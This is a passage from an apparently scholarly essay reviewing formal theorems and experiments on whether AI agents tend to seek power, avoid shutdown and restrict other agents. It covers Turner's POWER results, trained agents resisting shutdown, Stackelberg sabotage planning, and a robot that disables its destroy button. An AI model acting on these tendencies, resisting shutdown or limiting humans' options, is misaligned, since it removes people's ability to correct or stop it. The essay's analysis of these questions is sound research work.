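| State | POWER | g = 0.1 | g = 0.5 | g = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Left room, lower state | (2/3 + g/2)/(1 + g) | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Right room, lower state | 2/3 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The rooms are almost equivalent for an agent that cares little about what happens after the next step. The left room's disadvantage grows as the agent gives more weight to later steps.

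An action seeks more POWER than another if it leads, on average, to states with more POWER. The definition only compares actions. In *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, a blog post about the theorems, Turner considers a clown who steals millions of dollars from organised crime and then burns the money. The question of whether the clown gained power overall has no clear answer, but the theft sought POWER and the burning gave it up.

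### What "most reward functions" means

The figures in the table depend on the uniform distribution. If the analyst is certain that the agent's reward function gives 1 to shutdown and 0 to everything else, POWER is 1 at shutdown and 0 in both rooms. Turner and colleagues therefore looked for statements that hold whichever distribution the analyst starts from. They take a reward function, or a distribution over reward functions, consider every way of reassigning the same rewards to different states, and call the resulting collection an orbit.

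*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) gives a small example based on Pac-Man. The player can go left and die to a ghost, or go right and end with either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign rewards of 10, 5 and 0 to the three outcomes.

| Death | Cherry | Apple | Best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | death |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | death |
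| 5 | 10 | 0 | cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | apple |

Staying alive is best in four of the six cases. The count is the same for any three different rewards, not just 10, 5 and 0.

Turner and colleagues say that something holds for "most" reward functions when, in every orbit, at least as many permutations favour it as oppose it. This is weaker than the everyday meaning of "most" because it allows an even split. They prove separately when the split must be uneven in some orbits.

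The main theorem about POWER applies when one state's options contain a *copy* of another's, meaning that swapping the labels of some pairs of states turns every visit distribution available from the second state into one available from the first. (The theorem can ignore any distribution that is not the single best choice under any reward function.) In the example, the swap exchanges the two rooms' lower states and also their upper states. Staying in the lower left state becomes staying in the lower right state, and alternating on the left becomes alternating on the right.

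Whenever a reward function lets the agent get more from the left room than from the right, swapping the rewards in the same way lets the agent get more from the right room. Different reward functions remain different after the swap, so each one that favours the left has its own partner that favours the right. Those favouring the left can therefore never outnumber those favouring the right. In the right room, the agent can also stay in the upper state, an option with no counterpart on the left, so in some orbits more reward functions favour the right than the left. Turner and colleagues prove that the same argument works for POWER when the analyst permutes a whole distribution of reward functions.

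### When keeping options open is optimal

An agent with a single reward function has no reason to go somewhere just because agents with other reward functions would do well there, so it takes a separate theorem to show that the action that keeps more options open also tends to be optimal. Suppose two actions lead to separate parts of the environment, and the agent can enter each part only by taking the corresponding action. If the options after the first action contain a copy of the options after the second, then the first is optimal for at least as many permutations of any reward function as the second. This holds at every discount factor, but Turner and colleagues acknowledge that few environments are symmetrical enough to satisfy the condition.

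A second group of theorems has looser conditions but applies only to agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future, for which only where they end up matters. If such an agent can reach at least two states in which it could stay forever, then for any one of those states, most reward functions make it optimal to end up somewhere else. With a third such state, the majority is strict in some orbits. Shutdown is usually a single state that the agent can't leave, so an agent that should end up elsewhere must never enter it. In the two-room environment with uniform rewards, shutting down is optimal for only about 24% of reward functions.

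The conclusion is narrower for states that the agent can leave. For most reward functions, a robot that can idle in the centre of a room will not stay there permanently, but it may pass through. The theorems also don't establish that an agent with a discount factor just below 1 will avoid shutdown for most reward functions. Turner and colleagues leave that to future work.

Turner's post applies the reasoning to noughts and crosses, with random rewards for the final positions. At one point, every move but one ends the game, and the remaining move leaves five final positions open. If the agent cares a lot about the future, that move has a 50% chance of being optimal, while each of the others has a 10% chance.

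The post also gives an example in which seeking POWER is usually the wrong choice. The agent can go to a dead end or to a state with one further choice. Under one skewed distribution of rewards and one discount factor, the dead end is optimal about 91% of the time. This can happen because POWER is an average, so a few reward functions with very large gains can raise it even if most agents would do slightly better elsewhere.

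### Agents that do not optimise

Real agents rarely find the best policy, but Turner and Tadepalli showed that the counting argument doesn't require them to. They consider any decision procedure that takes an input, such as a reward function, and produces an outcome. The procedure is *retargetable* from outcomes A to outcomes B if, for every input that leads to A, there are n rearrangements of that input that lead to B. The rearranged inputs must all be different, so that none is counted twice. Then, in every orbit, at least n times as many inputs lead to B as to A. In the Pac-Man example, n is 2.

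Maximising utility is one retargetable procedure. Another picks a final outcome at random and ignores its input. A third reads a number from 1 to 6 and chooses death only if the number is 1. The theorem doesn't apply to a procedure that always chooses death, because that procedure isn't retargetable.

Turner and Tadepalli use the video game Montezuma's Revenge, in which treasure is spread over many rooms, to argue that better learning algorithms are more retargetable. DQN, an early deep learning algorithm, explores too poorly to leave the first room, so changing the rewards cannot retarget it to other rooms. An algorithm that explores well, such as Go-Explore, can learn to leave whenever the rewards favour something outside. Turner and Tadepalli expect sufficiently powerful planning algorithms to be retargetable as well. A STRIPS planner fits this description closely, because a user can redirect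 it by writing a new goal, but a hierarchical planner whose only methods are for delivering coffee cannot be redirected to stamps.

A retargetable procedure tends to keep a player alive only if it can be retargeted between final outcomes, rather than between the immediate rewards of moves. Suppose a player has five moves and will die unless it moves down. A procedure that chooses by immediate reward will usually pick one of the other four moves and die, while one that chooses by final outcome will usually move down.

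### Goals that an agent learns in training

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) extend the argument to a trained agent, whose learned goal may differ from the reward its trainers used. They define the *training-compatible goal set* as all the reward functions under which the agent's behaviour in training is optimal. In the video game CoinRun, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so the set includes both reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level. If somebody moves the coin, an agent that has learned the second goal runs past it.

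Krakovna and Kramar then place the trained agent in a new situation, where it can shut down or carry on. Let a be the reward of the shutdown state and b the reward of another state that the agent can keep revisiting. Let V be the discounted number of visits to that other state, where a visit on the next step counts as 1. Shutdown gives a once, while revisiting gives bV in total. If shutdown is optimal, a is at least bV, so a exceeds b whenever V is above 1. If we swap the two rewards, shutdown gives b and revisiting gives aV, which is more.

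The swap doesn't affect any state that the agent visited in training, so the new reward function is still compatible with training. If n states have V above 1, every goal that favours shutdown has n different partners that favour avoiding it, and at least n/(n + 1) of the goals favour avoiding it. At g = 0.9, a state in which the agent can stay forever has V above 1 if it is at most 22 steps away. With nine such states, at least 90% of the goals favour avoiding shutdown.

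The proof assumes that the agent learns a goal, that this goal is drawn at random from the training-compatible set, that there are finitely many states and actions, and that the discount factor is high. It also assumes that the agent can't reach any training state from the new situation. Given this and the random draw, nothing the agent learned about good and bad outcomes carries over.

Two further modeling choices make shutdown unattractive from the beginning. Krakovna and Kramar's agent collects the reward for shutdown only once, whereas the agent in Turner and colleagues' model collects it at every later step. If every state had the same positive reward, the first agent would avoid shutdown and the second would be indifferent. Rewards also can't be negative. If they could, an agent that expected only negative rewards might prefer to shut down and receive just one.

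### Counting reachable goals in STRIPS

A STRIPS problem has a goal instead of a reward function, but an analyst can average over goals in much the same way. Turner and colleagues' definitions allow a reward function that gives 1 to a single state and 0 to the rest. A STRIPS goal picks out a set of states, so its reward function gives 1 to each of them. Suppose the analyst lists some goals G, gives each a weight w(G) so that the weights add up to 1, and computes

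score(s) = Σ w(G) × g^(d(s, G) − 1)

Here d(s, G) is the number of actions in the shortest plan from s to G. A goal the robot can't reach adds nothing to the score, and one it has already achieved adds its full weight. If the robot can keep a goal true after achieving it, this score equals POWER for a robot whose goal comes from the list with those probabilities. It only approximates POWER over a broader range of goals.

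For the errands involving coffee, a sandwich and stamps, with equal weights and g = 0.9, the scores are as follows.

| State | Steps to coffee | Steps to sandwich | Steps to stamps | Score | Goals in reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 7 | 7 | 7 | 0.53 | 3/3 |
| At the office with money | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0.73 | 3/3 |
| At the café with money | 3 | 3 | 5 | 0.76 | 3/3 |
| At the café with coffee | 2 | none | none | 0.30 | 1/3 |
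| Switched off, nothing delivered | none | none | none | 0 | 0/3 |

The simple share in the last column can never rise during a plan. If the robot can reach a goal after some action, it could already reach that goal before, by taking the action first. The share therefore falls when the robot spends money or is shut down, but it doesn't rise when the robot gets money. The discounted score falls in the same two cases and does rise when the robot gets money, because every errand then takes fewer further actions.

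Buying the coffee lowers the score from 0.76 to 0.30, even though a robot on a coffee errand should buy it. Turner's post makes the same point about consumers, who gain money to spend it. An agent that pursues a goal competently will usually gain POWER for a while and then use it up.

Filling in each entry in the table means solving a planning problem, so a long list of goals can take a lot of computation. Ignoring the delete lists makes the problems easier and gives a score that is never lower than the true score. For example, the shortest relaxed plan for stamps, starting from the café, has four steps instead of five, because the robot still counts as being at the office after it has left for the post office.

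None of these scores appears in the robot's own plan. The trace of the coffee errand includes taking the money and perhaps a causal link from the money to the purchase. To find out that taking the money raised the score, somebody has to choose a list of goals, including some this robot doesn't have, and solve a planning problem for each. Similarly, in the two-room environment, an agent whose only reward is in the upper right state goes right to collect it, and would do so even if the lower right state didn't exist. Under the theorems, its action counts as POWER-seeking, but its reasoning doesn't have to include any step about power or keeping options open.

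An overseer with the domain file can still compute the score along a trace. The harmless coffee plan raises the score from 0.53 to 0.76 before the purchase, so a rise alone is not a warning. A step that raises the score but has no causal link to the goal would be more informative, because the robot would be gaining an ability its task doesn't require.

### Whether the theorems describe trained agents

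In May 2023, Turner added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, calling the post correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment" because its picture of reward was unrealistic. In reinforcement learning, rewards adjust the network during training, and the trained network doesn't necessarily try to obtain them. A theorem about agents that maximise a reward function may therefore describe few of the agents that people train.

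Turner's note describes the work on retargetability as more realistic, since that work treats the reward function as an input to training. Krakovna and Kramar likewise separate the learned goal from the training reward. But both lines of work depend on assumptions about how training turns rewards into goals. The objection applies much less to an explicit planner, because the user gives it a goal and it chooses its actions according to that goal.

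In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad also objects that the argument switches premises. A case for catastrophe requires showing that many agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently, while the theorems concern agents that avoid being shut down. Avoiding shutdown would explain why people couldn't stop an agent already pursuing such power, but not why the agent would pursue it. Turner and colleagues suggest that optimal agents will accumulate resources at the expense of others, but only as a conjecture. Thorstad adds that an agent could seek POWER in their sense to save the whales.

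This objection is correct about what the theorems prove. However, an agent that resists shutdown can be a problem even if it has no plan to disempower anyone, because shutting a system down is one way people can limit the damage from its mistakes.

Thorstad also objects that the other permutations of an agent's rewards are "motivationally inert", meaning they have no influence on what the agent does. Suppose an agent assigns a reward of 3 to shutdown, 2 to each of the upper and lower states of the left room, 1 to each of those in the right room, and 0 to the start and both entrances. These eight rewards can be assigned to the states in 1,680 different ways. An agent that maximises its long-run average reward strictly prefers shutdown in 321 of them and strictly prefers to avoid it in 1,210. But the agent in the example will shut down, because it acts on its actual rewards.

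The count could still matter if the agent might easily have ended up with one of the other arrangements. Thorstad doubts this for agents that can learn values. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, and it isn't mere luck that he doesn't have the opposite preference. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of things he could do multiplies the permutations that favour crime, but hardly makes him more likely to be a criminal. (He also argues that the count changes if a modeller replaces the single shutdown state with many harmless ones.)

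Turner and colleagues accept part of this. They write that some permutations may be more likely than others, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, although they think it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. Krakovna and Kramar narrow the disagreement further by ruling out permutations that conflict with the agent's training, but they treat all the remaining ones as equally likely. Thorstad's example of the old lady suggests that values learned in familiar situations also shape behaviour in unfamiliar ones. How far this holds for a particular AI system depends on how its training generalises, which neither the theorems nor the example can establish.

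### Which tendencies follow from random goals

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow considers what would follow if an agent's desires were random. Each way the world could turn out gets a random degree of desirability. These degrees are independent of one another and distributed symmetrically around the same average. In a single decision between two acts, such an agent is equally likely to prefer either one, whatever the acts are, even if the choice is between survival and destruction.

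Gallow does find that the agent tends to favor three kinds of acts: those that leave less to chance, those that preserve its desires, and those that give it more choices later. The first bias appears when there are at least three acts and the random degrees follow a normal distribution. The expected utility of an act with an uncertain result averages many random values, so it is rarely extreme. An act with a certain result is therefore more likely to be either the best or the worst available. Gallow finds no general bias toward survival, self-improvement or acquiring resources. Keeping a highly disruptive agent alive may even leave more to chance than destroying it.

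The second bias is disputed. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

Gallow's results are compatible with Turner and colleagues' theorems. Suppose an agent can shut down or stay on, and staying on leads to coffee, a sandwich or stamps. If the agent can choose among the three later, shutdown is best with probability 1/4. The probability is 1/2 if chance will choose among them with equal odds, or if we compare shutdown with any one fixed plan, such as getting coffee. The tendency to stay on comes entirely from the agent's later choice.

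Gallow also objects to equating having more options with having more power, because more options take longer to think about and having more than others may cause resentment. He points out that being a billionaire would help him pursue his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one because it would take too much time. The MDP model doesn't account for the time or effort an agent spends deliberating, but a modeller can represent the time or effort it takes to gain an option, and the option may not be worth it.

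### Options that power cannot rank

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends a modest version of the claim without assuming rewards at every step. The agent moves through a decision tree to a final outcome, and its utility function over outcomes is drawn at random from a distribution. Tarsney assumes this distribution doesn't favour any outcome over another, rules out no range of utility functions, and gives zero probability to an agent that values all outcomes equally. One position in the tree is more powerful than another if it gives the agent a wider range of available probability distributions over outcomes.

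The strength of the result depends on what "wider" means. If one position offers everything another does and something more, a random agent is more likely to choose the first position. If the first position extends the other's range in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it. Survival roughly fits the first case, because an agent that is still running could usually get the same result as a destroyed one by doing nothing.

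Gallow warns that some definitions of power make its usefulness true by definition and therefore uninteresting. Tarsney replies that such simple results still have consequences. An agent will accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome in order to reach a position that extends its range in every direction.

Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so these comparisons often give no answer. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions can predict what random agents will tend to choose. In a version of his example with four outcomes, one position lets the agent eliminate an outcome, leaving equal chances of the other three. Another lets it raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others.

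| Agent's utilities | Eliminate one outcome | Raise one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| One outcome is worth 0, the rest 1 | 1 | 5/6 |
| One outcome is worth 1, the rest 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that dislikes only one outcome wants protection from it, while an agent that likes only one outcome wants a better chance of reaching it. We can't tell which position an agent with random goals is more likely to choose unless we know which kind of agent is more common.

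POWER gives a complete ranking of states only after the analyst has chosen a distribution of reward functions, and a different distribution can reverse the order. The score for STRIPS goals also depends on the list of goals and their weights. Tarsney considers a similar measure, the highest probability with which an agent can bring about an event, averaged over all events. It too gives a complete ranking, so the negative result applies to it.

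The difficulty largely disappears for an agent that could gain nearly absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Such power has very high value under almost every utility function, so easy-to-please and hard-to-please agents would both want it unless they had to give up too much to get it or already expected to do well. Tarsney therefore expects the theory to be more useful for predicting the behaviour of an AI system with a good chance of gaining that much power. It would be less useful for systems in a world like the present one, where nobody can come close to absolute power and pursuing power usually carries large risks.

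## Power over other agents

POWER measures how much one agent can do, but people who worry about powerful AI systems usually also want to know how much everyone else could still do. If the coffee robot finds a shorter route to the café, it can do more without limiting anyone else. If it takes the only key to a meeting room, it gains almost no POWER, because it could already have taken the key from its hook in one step. But a colleague who needs the room can't get in.

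### Side effects on facts, goals and routines

*Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) defines three kinds of side effect for plans. A *fluent side effect* is a fact that is not part of the goal and that changes from false at the start to true at the end, or the reverse.

The seven-step coffee plan makes five such changes: the robot has the key, the key is off its hook, the cupboard is open, the cupboard is no longer locked, and the money is no longer in it. The count depends on the choice of fluents, and would be three if the key and the cupboard had one fluent each instead of two. Not every such change is harmful, since a colleague who wants the stapler from the cupboard now needs one step instead of three.

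A plan has a *goal side effect* on another agent if that agent could have reached some goal it might have from the initial state, using only its own actions, but cannot reach it from the state in which the plan ends. Suppose the cupboard key also opens a meeting room, and a colleague can take the key from its hook and unlock the room. After the coffee plan, the robot has the key and the colleague has no action for getting it back, so the colleague can no longer unlock the room.

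If we add an action for hanging the key on its hook, the plan can undo this side effect with an eighth step. A planner looking for the shortest plan leaves that step out, because the goal of delivering the coffee is met without it. The robot therefore controls the meeting room without any reasoning about control. A causal link explains why the robot took the key, but keeping the key is not a step, so nothing in the plan explains why the robot still has it.

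To compare plans, Klassen and colleagues add up the goals that each plan blocks:

score(plan) = Σ w(G, i) × [agent i can no longer reach G]

The sum covers a list of pairs, each with a goal G and an agent i who could reach G at the start. The bracket is 1 if the plan has put G out of i's reach and 0 otherwise, and w(G, i) is a weight. If the weight is the probability that agent i will act next and want G, the score is the probability that the plan stops the next agent from reaching its goal. Klassen and colleagues also suggest using the weights to keep goals within reach of people who probably won't pursue them but should be free to.

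Suppose the next colleague will want the meeting room with probability 0.3, the money with probability 0.1 and the stapler with probability 0.6.

| Coffee plan | Steps | Fluent side effects | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the key | 7 | 5 | 0.4 |
| Return the key | 8 | 3 | 0.1 |

Every coffee plan scores at least 0.1 because it uses up the money. With weights that add up to 1, the score equals the fall in the share of goals within reach, the same share we calculated earlier for the robot.

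A *policy side effect* occurs when a particular routine for reaching a goal stops working. If the robot left the key on a desk where the colleague could pick it up, the colleague could still get into the meeting room, but would have to make a new plan if their routine was to go to the hook. Every goal side effect is also a policy side effect, since no routine can achieve an unreachable goal.

Some earlier methods for avoiding side effects in MDPs have an agent preserve its own abilities. Klassen and colleagues use the example of a tall robot to explain why this isn't enough. If the robot puts an object on a high shelf, it can still use the object, but shorter agents can't.

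### Putting side effects into the cost of a plan

An ordinary planner does not use these scores, so Klassen and colleagues translate the original problem into one with action costs. An existing planner can then minimise side effects by searching for the plan with the lowest total cost.

The translation for fluent side effects adds an action called `end`, which becomes available once the original goal is true and stops the robot from acting further. The planner must then apply one of two bookkeeping actions to every fluent outside the goal. One has cost 0 and requires the fluent to have its initial value, and the other has cost 1 and requires the fluent to have changed. The coffee problem has nine such fluents, and the total cost of their bookkeeping actions is 5 if the robot keeps the key and 3 if the robot returns the key.

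The robot's own actions all have zero cost, so the planner would rank a plan with a hundred unnecessary trips to the café equal to the same plan with none. A modeller could prevent this by giving each action a very small cost.

For goal side effects, the planner must work out what other agents could do. After the robot has finished, an action called `clone` copies the value of every fluent. For each goal on the list, the planner restores the copied state, switches to the actions of the agent concerned and tries to reach the goal. If it succeeds, it can mark the goal as achieved without adding to the plan's cost. Otherwise it adds the goal's weight. The lowest-cost plan in the office example therefore has the robot hang up the key and the colleague later take it and unlock the meeting room. Unlike the plain eight-step plan, this one includes the colleague's use of the key, which is the reason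 for returning it.

Routines don't require a new search. The translation regresses the colleague's goal through the final steps of the routine, and the planner can mark the routine as able to reach the goal if any of the resulting sets of facts is true when the robot finishes. Klassen and colleagues proved that all three translations are correct, meaning that their optimal plans begin with plans that have the lowest possible score.

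### Wildlife, aircraft and painted floors

They first tested the method on a small problem of their own. A robot truck crosses a grid to reach a factory, leaving oil on every cell it touches. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, a raccoon may want to wash its hands in a fountain, and neither animal can enter an oily cell. The truck can clean at most three cells. An ordinary plan blocked all three of these goals, while the plan that minimised goal side effects blocked only one.

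The other tests used three domains from planning competitions. In *Planning to Avoid Side Effects (Technical Appendix)*, Klassen and colleagues divided each domain among separate agents, which were aircraft, warehouse hoists or robots that paint floor tiles. The painting robots can easily get in one another's way, because no robot can stand on a painted tile. Results for four of the problems were as follows.

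| Problem | Ordinary plan: facts changed | Ordinary plan: goals blocked | Fewest facts changed: facts changed | Fewest facts changed: goals blocked | Fewest goals blocked: goals blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife | 17 | 3 | 13 | 3 | 1 |
| Floor tiles A | 6 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Floor tiles C | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Storage C | 14 | 2 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Changing less of the world therefore doesn't reliably leave other agents free. It didn't help the animals, and in the first floor problem it blocked a goal that was still achievable under the ordinary plan.

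Plans that minimised goal side effects blocked no goals in any of the eleven competition problems. This is limited evidence for the method, because ordinary plans also blocked none in seven of the problems, and three of the other four are the same storage problem with different numbers of irrelevant objects. The method made more difference to routines. In one floor problem, it reduced the number of broken routines from eight to one. Klassen and colleagues say it is difficult to draw conclusions about the quality of the plans, because so much depends on details such as how many actions in a domain are irreversible.

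The effect on computing time was clearer. Finding an ordinary plan took half a second at most, and finding one that avoided side effects took roughly ten times as long or more. Minimising goal side effects took between 14 and 97 seconds. When the researchers added two irrelevant duplicates of each object to the storage problem, the translation time alone rose from about 1 second to about 50.

These translations put the robot's original goal first and use side effects only to choose among plans that achieve it. *Be Considerate* (2021) describes a more flexible version for reinforcement learning, in which "caring" coefficients set how much the effects on others count against the agent's own reward. Giving others more weight can make an agent do less. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) reports tests with language-model agents that could do one another favours. Among favours that could act as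 traps, a penalty for harming an absent team reduced the harm rate from 43.9% to 24.1%, but the agents also granted fewer favours (70.5% instead of 77.5%).

### Planning to restrict somebody

Klassen and colleagues warn that people could use the same techniques to find a plan that achieves a goal while deliberately restricting other agents. This is easy to write with the definitions, by looking for the plan with the highest score instead of the lowest.

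Their translation for goal side effects is harder to reverse. It lets the planner accept the penalty for a blocked goal, equal to the goal's weight, without first trying to reach the goal. This does no harm as long as the penalty is high enough to discourage it. If blocked goals earned a reward instead, the planner could collect it by marking every goal as blocked. A single plan proves that the colleague can still get into the meeting room, but to prove that the colleague can't, the planner has to rule out every plan the colleague might try.

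*Stackelberg Planning* (Speicher, Steinmetz and colleagues, 2018) deals with this harder problem by dividing the actions of a STRIPS problem between a leader, who moves first, and a follower, who has a goal. The leader's only goal is to make the follower's lowest-cost plan as costly as possible, at the lowest cost to itself. A solution is the set of all the best trade-offs between the two costs.

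Suppose the robot is the leader, and the follower is a colleague who would need seven steps to fetch coffee. If the robot does nothing, the colleague can still get coffee in seven steps. If the robot uses one step to take the key, the colleague can't get coffee at all. No other option is worth considering. Taking the key is also the first step of the robot's own coffee errand, so an observer can't tell from that step alone whether the robot is sabotaging the colleague or fetching coffee.

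Speicher and colleagues tested their algorithm on several domains, including some in which the leader removed roads from a transport network. In many of the networks, removing a few roads made delivery impossible, while in others the leader could not raise the follower's cost at all. In almost all the Sokoban puzzles, where the player pushes boxes around a warehouse, a few extra walls made the puzzle unsolvable.

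*On the Computational Complexity of Stackelberg Planning and Meta-Operator Verification* (Behnke and Steinmetz, 2024) compares the difficulty of classical planning, in which an agent tries to reach a goal, with that of Stackelberg planning, in which one agent tries to block another's goal. Both problems are PSPACE-complete when plans can be any length. If plans can grow only polynomially with the size of the problem, classical planning is NP-complete, because a program can quickly check a proposed plan. Stackelberg planning is then complete for Σ₂ᵖ, the next level up, because a solution must hold against every possible reply. Unless NP and Σ₂ᵖ are equal, translating a Stackelberg problem compactly into classical planning can make the plans exponentially longer.

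### POWER with two agents

A Stackelberg leader restricts the follower because the problem sets this as its goal. In *Instrumental convergence*, Harris and simonsdsuo (2022) investigated whether restricting another agent can also be useful to an agent with unrelated goals. They placed a simulated human and a simulated AI in a maze of 31 cells and gave each many random reward functions, with no connection between the human's rewards and the AI's. The human first learned the best policy for each of its reward functions. The researchers then froze these policies and let the AI learn its best response to each.

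They then calculated each agent's POWER for every pair of positions, averaging over the pairs of reward functions, and correlated the two agents' results. A negative correlation means that positions good for one agent tend to be bad for the other.

| Discount factor | Agents can share a cell | Agents cannot share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| 0.99 | −0.32 | −0.45 |

All four correlations are negative even though the agents' goals are independent. When the agents could no longer pass through each other, the conflict became milder for short-sighted agents, because both did worse when side by side, but more severe for far-sighted ones. The far-sighted AI had its highest POWER when the human was in a dead-end corridor and the AI was close enough to block the exit. Evidence of this advantage appeared fairly abruptly as the discount factor rose above about 0.9.

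The experiment gives the AI a large advantage, since it learns how the human behaves while the human never adapts to the AI. The results also come from a single maze and are averaged over goals, so they don't establish that an AI with a given goal would block the corridor. But the results show that an agent can benefit from restricting a person even when its rewards have nothing to do with that person.

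### Assistants and bystanders

Helping one person can restrict another. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained simulated assistants to help a user on small grids that also contained a bystander. They measured the bystander's control by how strongly its actions influenced the state of the grid three steps later. In 27% to 96% of layouts, depending on the assistant's abilities and objective, the bystander had less control with the trained assistant than with one that acted at random.

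Both extremes came from assistants that could move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps. The figure was 96% when the assistant inferred the user's goal and worked towards it, and 27% when it tried to increase the user's general control over the grid. Yang and colleagues suggest that the first assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise and froze it to get rid of them.

Some of the losses came from inaction. In one layout, the bystander started in a corner behind a box, and the trained assistant didn't move the box because the user's goal never appeared there. A random assistant would sometimes move it. Under Klassen and colleagues' definition, leaving the bystander trapped would not be a goal side effect, because the bystander couldn't leave at the start either. Whether an agent has taken power from somebody therefore depends on what we compare the outcome with.

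Yang and colleagues also trained assistants to increase the sum of the user's and the bystander's control. Among 106 layouts in which the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, this training raised the bystander's control in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest, but it also reduced the user's reward.

A simple sum allows large gains for one person to outweigh another person's losses. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a measure that limits this. They first calculate C(h, G), the discounted probability that person h would attain goal G, and then combine these values into the person's power I(h) and the power P of everyone together:

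I(h) = log₂ Σ C(h, G)²

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−I(h))

These formulas use one setting of their parameters. Somebody who is certain to attain whichever of four goals they choose has 2 bits of power. Somebody who has only a 50% chance of attaining each has 0 bits, the same as somebody who can attain only one goal but is certain to attain it. If two people have 2 bits each, P is 1. If one has 4 bits and the other has none, P is about −0.09, although the total number of bits is the same. When two people have 1 bit each, no gain for one of them can make up for reducing the other to 0.

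### Timing, consent and authority

Klassen and colleagues assume that the robot finishes its plan before anyone else acts. Their score is therefore the same whether the robot hangs up the key as soon as it has opened the cupboard or only after delivering the coffee, since both eight-step plans end in the same state. But in the second plan, a colleague who needs the meeting room has to wait until the robot is back from the café. The score also covers only the next goal somebody pursues, not a sequence of goals.

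Other models let several agents act during the same period but usually keep the other agents' behaviour fixed, as Yang and colleagues do. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (2024) uses the example of a robot chef in a shared student kitchen and treats the other kitchen users as part of the environment. Real colleagues would respond if a robot kept taking the key, perhaps by hiding the key or making a copy.

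None of these scores depends on whether anyone agreed to what the robot did. If the colleague lends the robot the key, the final state can be the same as if the robot takes it without asking. A modeller can add a fluent `may-use-key`, make it a precondition of taking the key, and include an action for asking permission. The plan will then include asking, but only because asking makes the fluent true. If the domain also contained a shorter way to make it true by deceiving the colleague, a planner looking for the shortest plan would use it. To represent consent properly, the modeller would have to specify which ways of obtaining a "yes" count.

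Restricting someone can also be legitimate. In one domain used by Speicher and colleagues, the leader is a network administrator who closes ports and patches software, and the follower is an attacker trying to break in. The saboteur who removes roads faces a problem of the same form. A modeller can give the attacker's goal no weight, but that choice depends on a judgment about who is entitled to do what, and the planner cannot derive that judgment from the actions.

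Heitzig and Potham represent social norms through predictions of how people behave. They expect their robot to follow norms that help people attain their goals, because breaking one would upset plans that rely on it. The robot therefore has a reason to respect a person's authority only to the extent that this increases people's power. In their analysis of a robot with a pause button and a destroy button, the robot usually leaves the pause button working unless a pause is too likely or would deprive the person of too much help. But in most cases it disables the destroy button, because being destroyed would permanently end its help. Heitzig and Potham leave open whether this is undesirable, since the robot does it only when it increases human power by their measure. That measure has no term for the person's right to decide whether to destroy the robot.

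## Choosing which states and resources the model contains

In the office example, keeping the key counted against the robot only because someone had listed the meeting room among the colleague's possible goals and given it a weight of 0.3. POWER also depends on the modeller's choices, in this case how they divide the world into states. A small change to either the goals or the states can reverse the conclusion about whether an agent is gaining power, even if the agent does the same thing.

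### Dreamland

Thorstad changes Turner and colleagues' two-room environment by replacing the single shutdown state with a large network of states that he calls Dreamland. The agent can move from any Dreamland state to any other in one step but can never leave. Each state stands for a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep.

If Dreamland is large enough, the agent's options there include a copy of its options in either room. Three states are enough if the agent can also stay where it is, with one corresponding to the right room's entrance and the other two to its lower and upper states. The theorem about keeping options open, which also made shutdown unattractive, then implies that entering Dreamland is optimal for at least as many permutations of any reward function as entering a room.

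The size of Dreamland matters a lot. Suppose that every state has an independent random reward between 0 and 1, that the agent can stay in any Dreamland state, and that it maximises its long-run average reward. If Dreamland has only one state, it is the original shutdown state.

| States in Dreamland | Reward functions for which entering it is best |
|---|---|
| 1 | 24% |
| 3 | 49% |
| 10 | 76% |
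| 100 | 97% |

Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders of the theorems with a dilemma. They can accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then the danger is easy to remove, because developers could teach their systems about Dreamland. Or they can say that a sophisticated agent would notice how similar the states are and value them all about equally. Thorstad has some sympathy for this answer, but points out that defenders who give it must abandon the counting argument. If a hundred ways of counting sheep are worth no more to the agent than one shutdown state, we can't infer much from shutdown being a single state.

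Accepting that agents would enter Dreamland concedes less than Thorstad suggests, because nothing in the model can interrupt them there. A real computer that counts sheep needs electricity, and people can unplug it, so an agent that wanted to count sheep forever would have a reason to stop them. Dreamland would therefore be a safe substitute for shutdown only if its designers could guarantee that it would run without interruption.

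The other side of the dilemma is harder to avoid. If all hundred Dreamland states share one random reward, entering is best for 24% of reward functions, as it was with a single state. The environment is the same as in the last row of the table, and the only change is an assumption about which differences between states the agent's goals could depend on. Justifying that assumption requires some knowledge of the agent's goals, but the theorems were attractive because they seemed to require little such knowledge.

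### Whether the environment settles the question

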